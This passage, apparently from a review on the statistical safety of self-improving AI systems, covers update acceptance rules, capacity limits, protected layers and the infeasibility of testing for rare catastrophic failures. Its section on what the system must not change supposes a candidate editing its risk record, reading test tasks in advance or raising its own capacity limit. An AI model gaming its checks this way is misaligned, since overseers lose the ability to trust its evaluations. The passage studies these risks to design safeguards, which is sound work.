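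A related method, high-confidence policy improvement, can evaluate a new policy from records of what older policies did, which is useful when trying the new policy would be dangerous. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies this method to self-driving cars. The system adopts a new policy only if a cautious estimate of its performance is above the estimate for the current policy. The estimate for the current policy has no safety margin, so if its test data happen to understate its performance, the new policy is easier to accept.

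### When the system changes its own test data

Updates can also change the tasks a system faces. If a coding agent improves at small repairs, people may start giving it larger ones, and a test on the old tasks is then a poor measure of how well it does the new work. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier methods for medical software control errors only if the data come from the same source throughout.

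*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine. Its design keeps the language model frozen and limits changes to the instructions and code around it. Each change is tested against a fixed error budget, with an allowance for how the agent's own updates affect the data. The known guarantees are conjectured, but not proven, to hold when updates affect the data in this way.

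Sengupta reports that the whole set of methods raised the number of solved coding problems from 24 to 28 out of 52 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. These were single runs without the component based on the Statistical Gödel Machine, which took too long, so they provide no evidence about its acceptance rule.

### Reusing the same test data

Fresh tasks can be expensive, but a system can safely reuse one test set many times if all its candidates come from a sufficiently limited family of models. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* measures a family's capacity by its VC dimension. For models that answer yes or no, this is the size of the largest set of examples that the family can label in every possible way.

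For example, a system might answer yes when a polynomial in x is positive. For any yes-or-no labels on d + 1 different values of x, some polynomial of degree at most d gives the right answers. If the system raises the degree whenever this improves its fit to 100 examples, it can fit them all by degree 99, even if the labels are random. A perfect score is then no evidence that it will do well on new examples.

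According to the central theorem, a finite number of examples is enough to guarantee learning, whatever source they come from, if and only if the set of all models the system could reach by modifying itself has a bounded VC dimension. Standard theory gives a sufficient number of examples when the dimension is bounded, but when it is unbounded, for any number of examples there is some source for which that number is not enough.

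The paper turns this into an acceptance rule. Before seeing the test data, the designer fixes a family of models with bounded capacity, and every candidate must belong to it. The test set must be large enough that, with high probability, every model in the family has a test score within ε of its true score. A candidate must beat the incumbent by at least 2ε + τ on the test set. Then, even if both scores are off by ε in the candidate's favour, its true score is still at least τ higher than the incumbent's.

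The system can then test any number of candidates on one test set, but it can accept only a limited number of them. If the first model is wrong 30% of the time, the best in the family is wrong 10% of the time and τ is one percentage point, the system can make at most 20 changes. The method also needs a lot of data when capacity is large. Ignoring constant factors, a VC dimension of 1,000 requires about 10 million examples for an ε of one percentage point. This makes the method hard to use for a network with billions of parameters, which Example B may involve.

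The Statistical Gödel Machine does not need the limit on capacity, because it freezes each candidate before drawing new tasks. The theorem is also about the worst possible source of data, so a system without the limit loses a guarantee but may still learn well in practice. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) draws on the theorem to warn more strongly that an AI whose capacity grows without limit may stop generalising from the finite number of corrections people can give it. The theorem supports this only as a possibility.

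### What the system must not change

All these guarantees depend on parts of the system that candidates cannot alter, such as the protected layer of the Statistical Gödel Machine. Wu and colleagues require a separate justification for any change to that layer. A candidate that could edit the record of how much of the allowed risk has been used might reset the test count to 1, and one that could read the tasks in advance might store the answers. The limit on capacity needs the same protection, since a system rewarded for fitting its data could increase its reward by raising it.

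Some practical systems follow the same principle. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) keeps every safeguard outside the code that the agent may edit, and scans test records for cheating. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) allows changes to the evaluator only when its results differ from those of a real-world evaluation. The system can therefore repair a faulty scoring script if a more reliable measurement is available.

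### Averages and rare disasters

An error budget limits mistakes about average performance. Suppose a candidate solves 82% of tasks, up from 80%, but destroys the user's data once in a billion tasks. Its average is still higher, so accepting it does not count as a false acceptance. A test with a million tasks would have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not bound catastrophic losses.

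Ruling out a failure rate above p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p trials without a failure, because (1 − p)^n falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. At a thousand trials a second, the 3 × 10^11 trials needed for a rate of one in 10^11 would take nine and a half years. The next candidate is a different program, so it needs a new series of trials.

Reducing a test's error probability tenfold takes a modest number of extra comparisons, but showing that a failure is ten times rarer takes ten times as many trials. An error budget can therefore keep a billion decisions about averages reliable without ruling out that one of the accepted changes will cause a disaster.

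The difficulty remains even if the score gives disasters more weight. If one disaster counts as much as a million ordinary failures, one disaster in 100 million tasks cancels out a gain of one percentage point. Confirming that the candidate is better overall then takes about 300 million trials without a disaster.

Aircraft software engineers faced this problem long ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets this requirement fails once in 10^10 hours on average, so testing one copy until it failed would be expected to take more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

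Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten testing enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Combining several separately written programs would help if they failed independently, but confirming their independence at such low failure rates would also take too much testing.

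In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered what we can predict from a program's record of running without failure. Suppose we initially know nothing about the program's failure rate and treat all rates as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another s hours without one is t/(t + s). So a program that has run for a million hours without a failure has only an even chance of doing so for another million. For a 99% chance, it would first need 99 million hours without a failure.

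Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely but are quick to test. If a program makes one decision a day and each trial takes a tenth of a second, testing takes about 16 months instead of a million years. Some self-modification decisions may qualify, such as a yearly edit to the goal code. But each trial has to reproduce the circumstances of a real decision, and someone has to know which answer was right.
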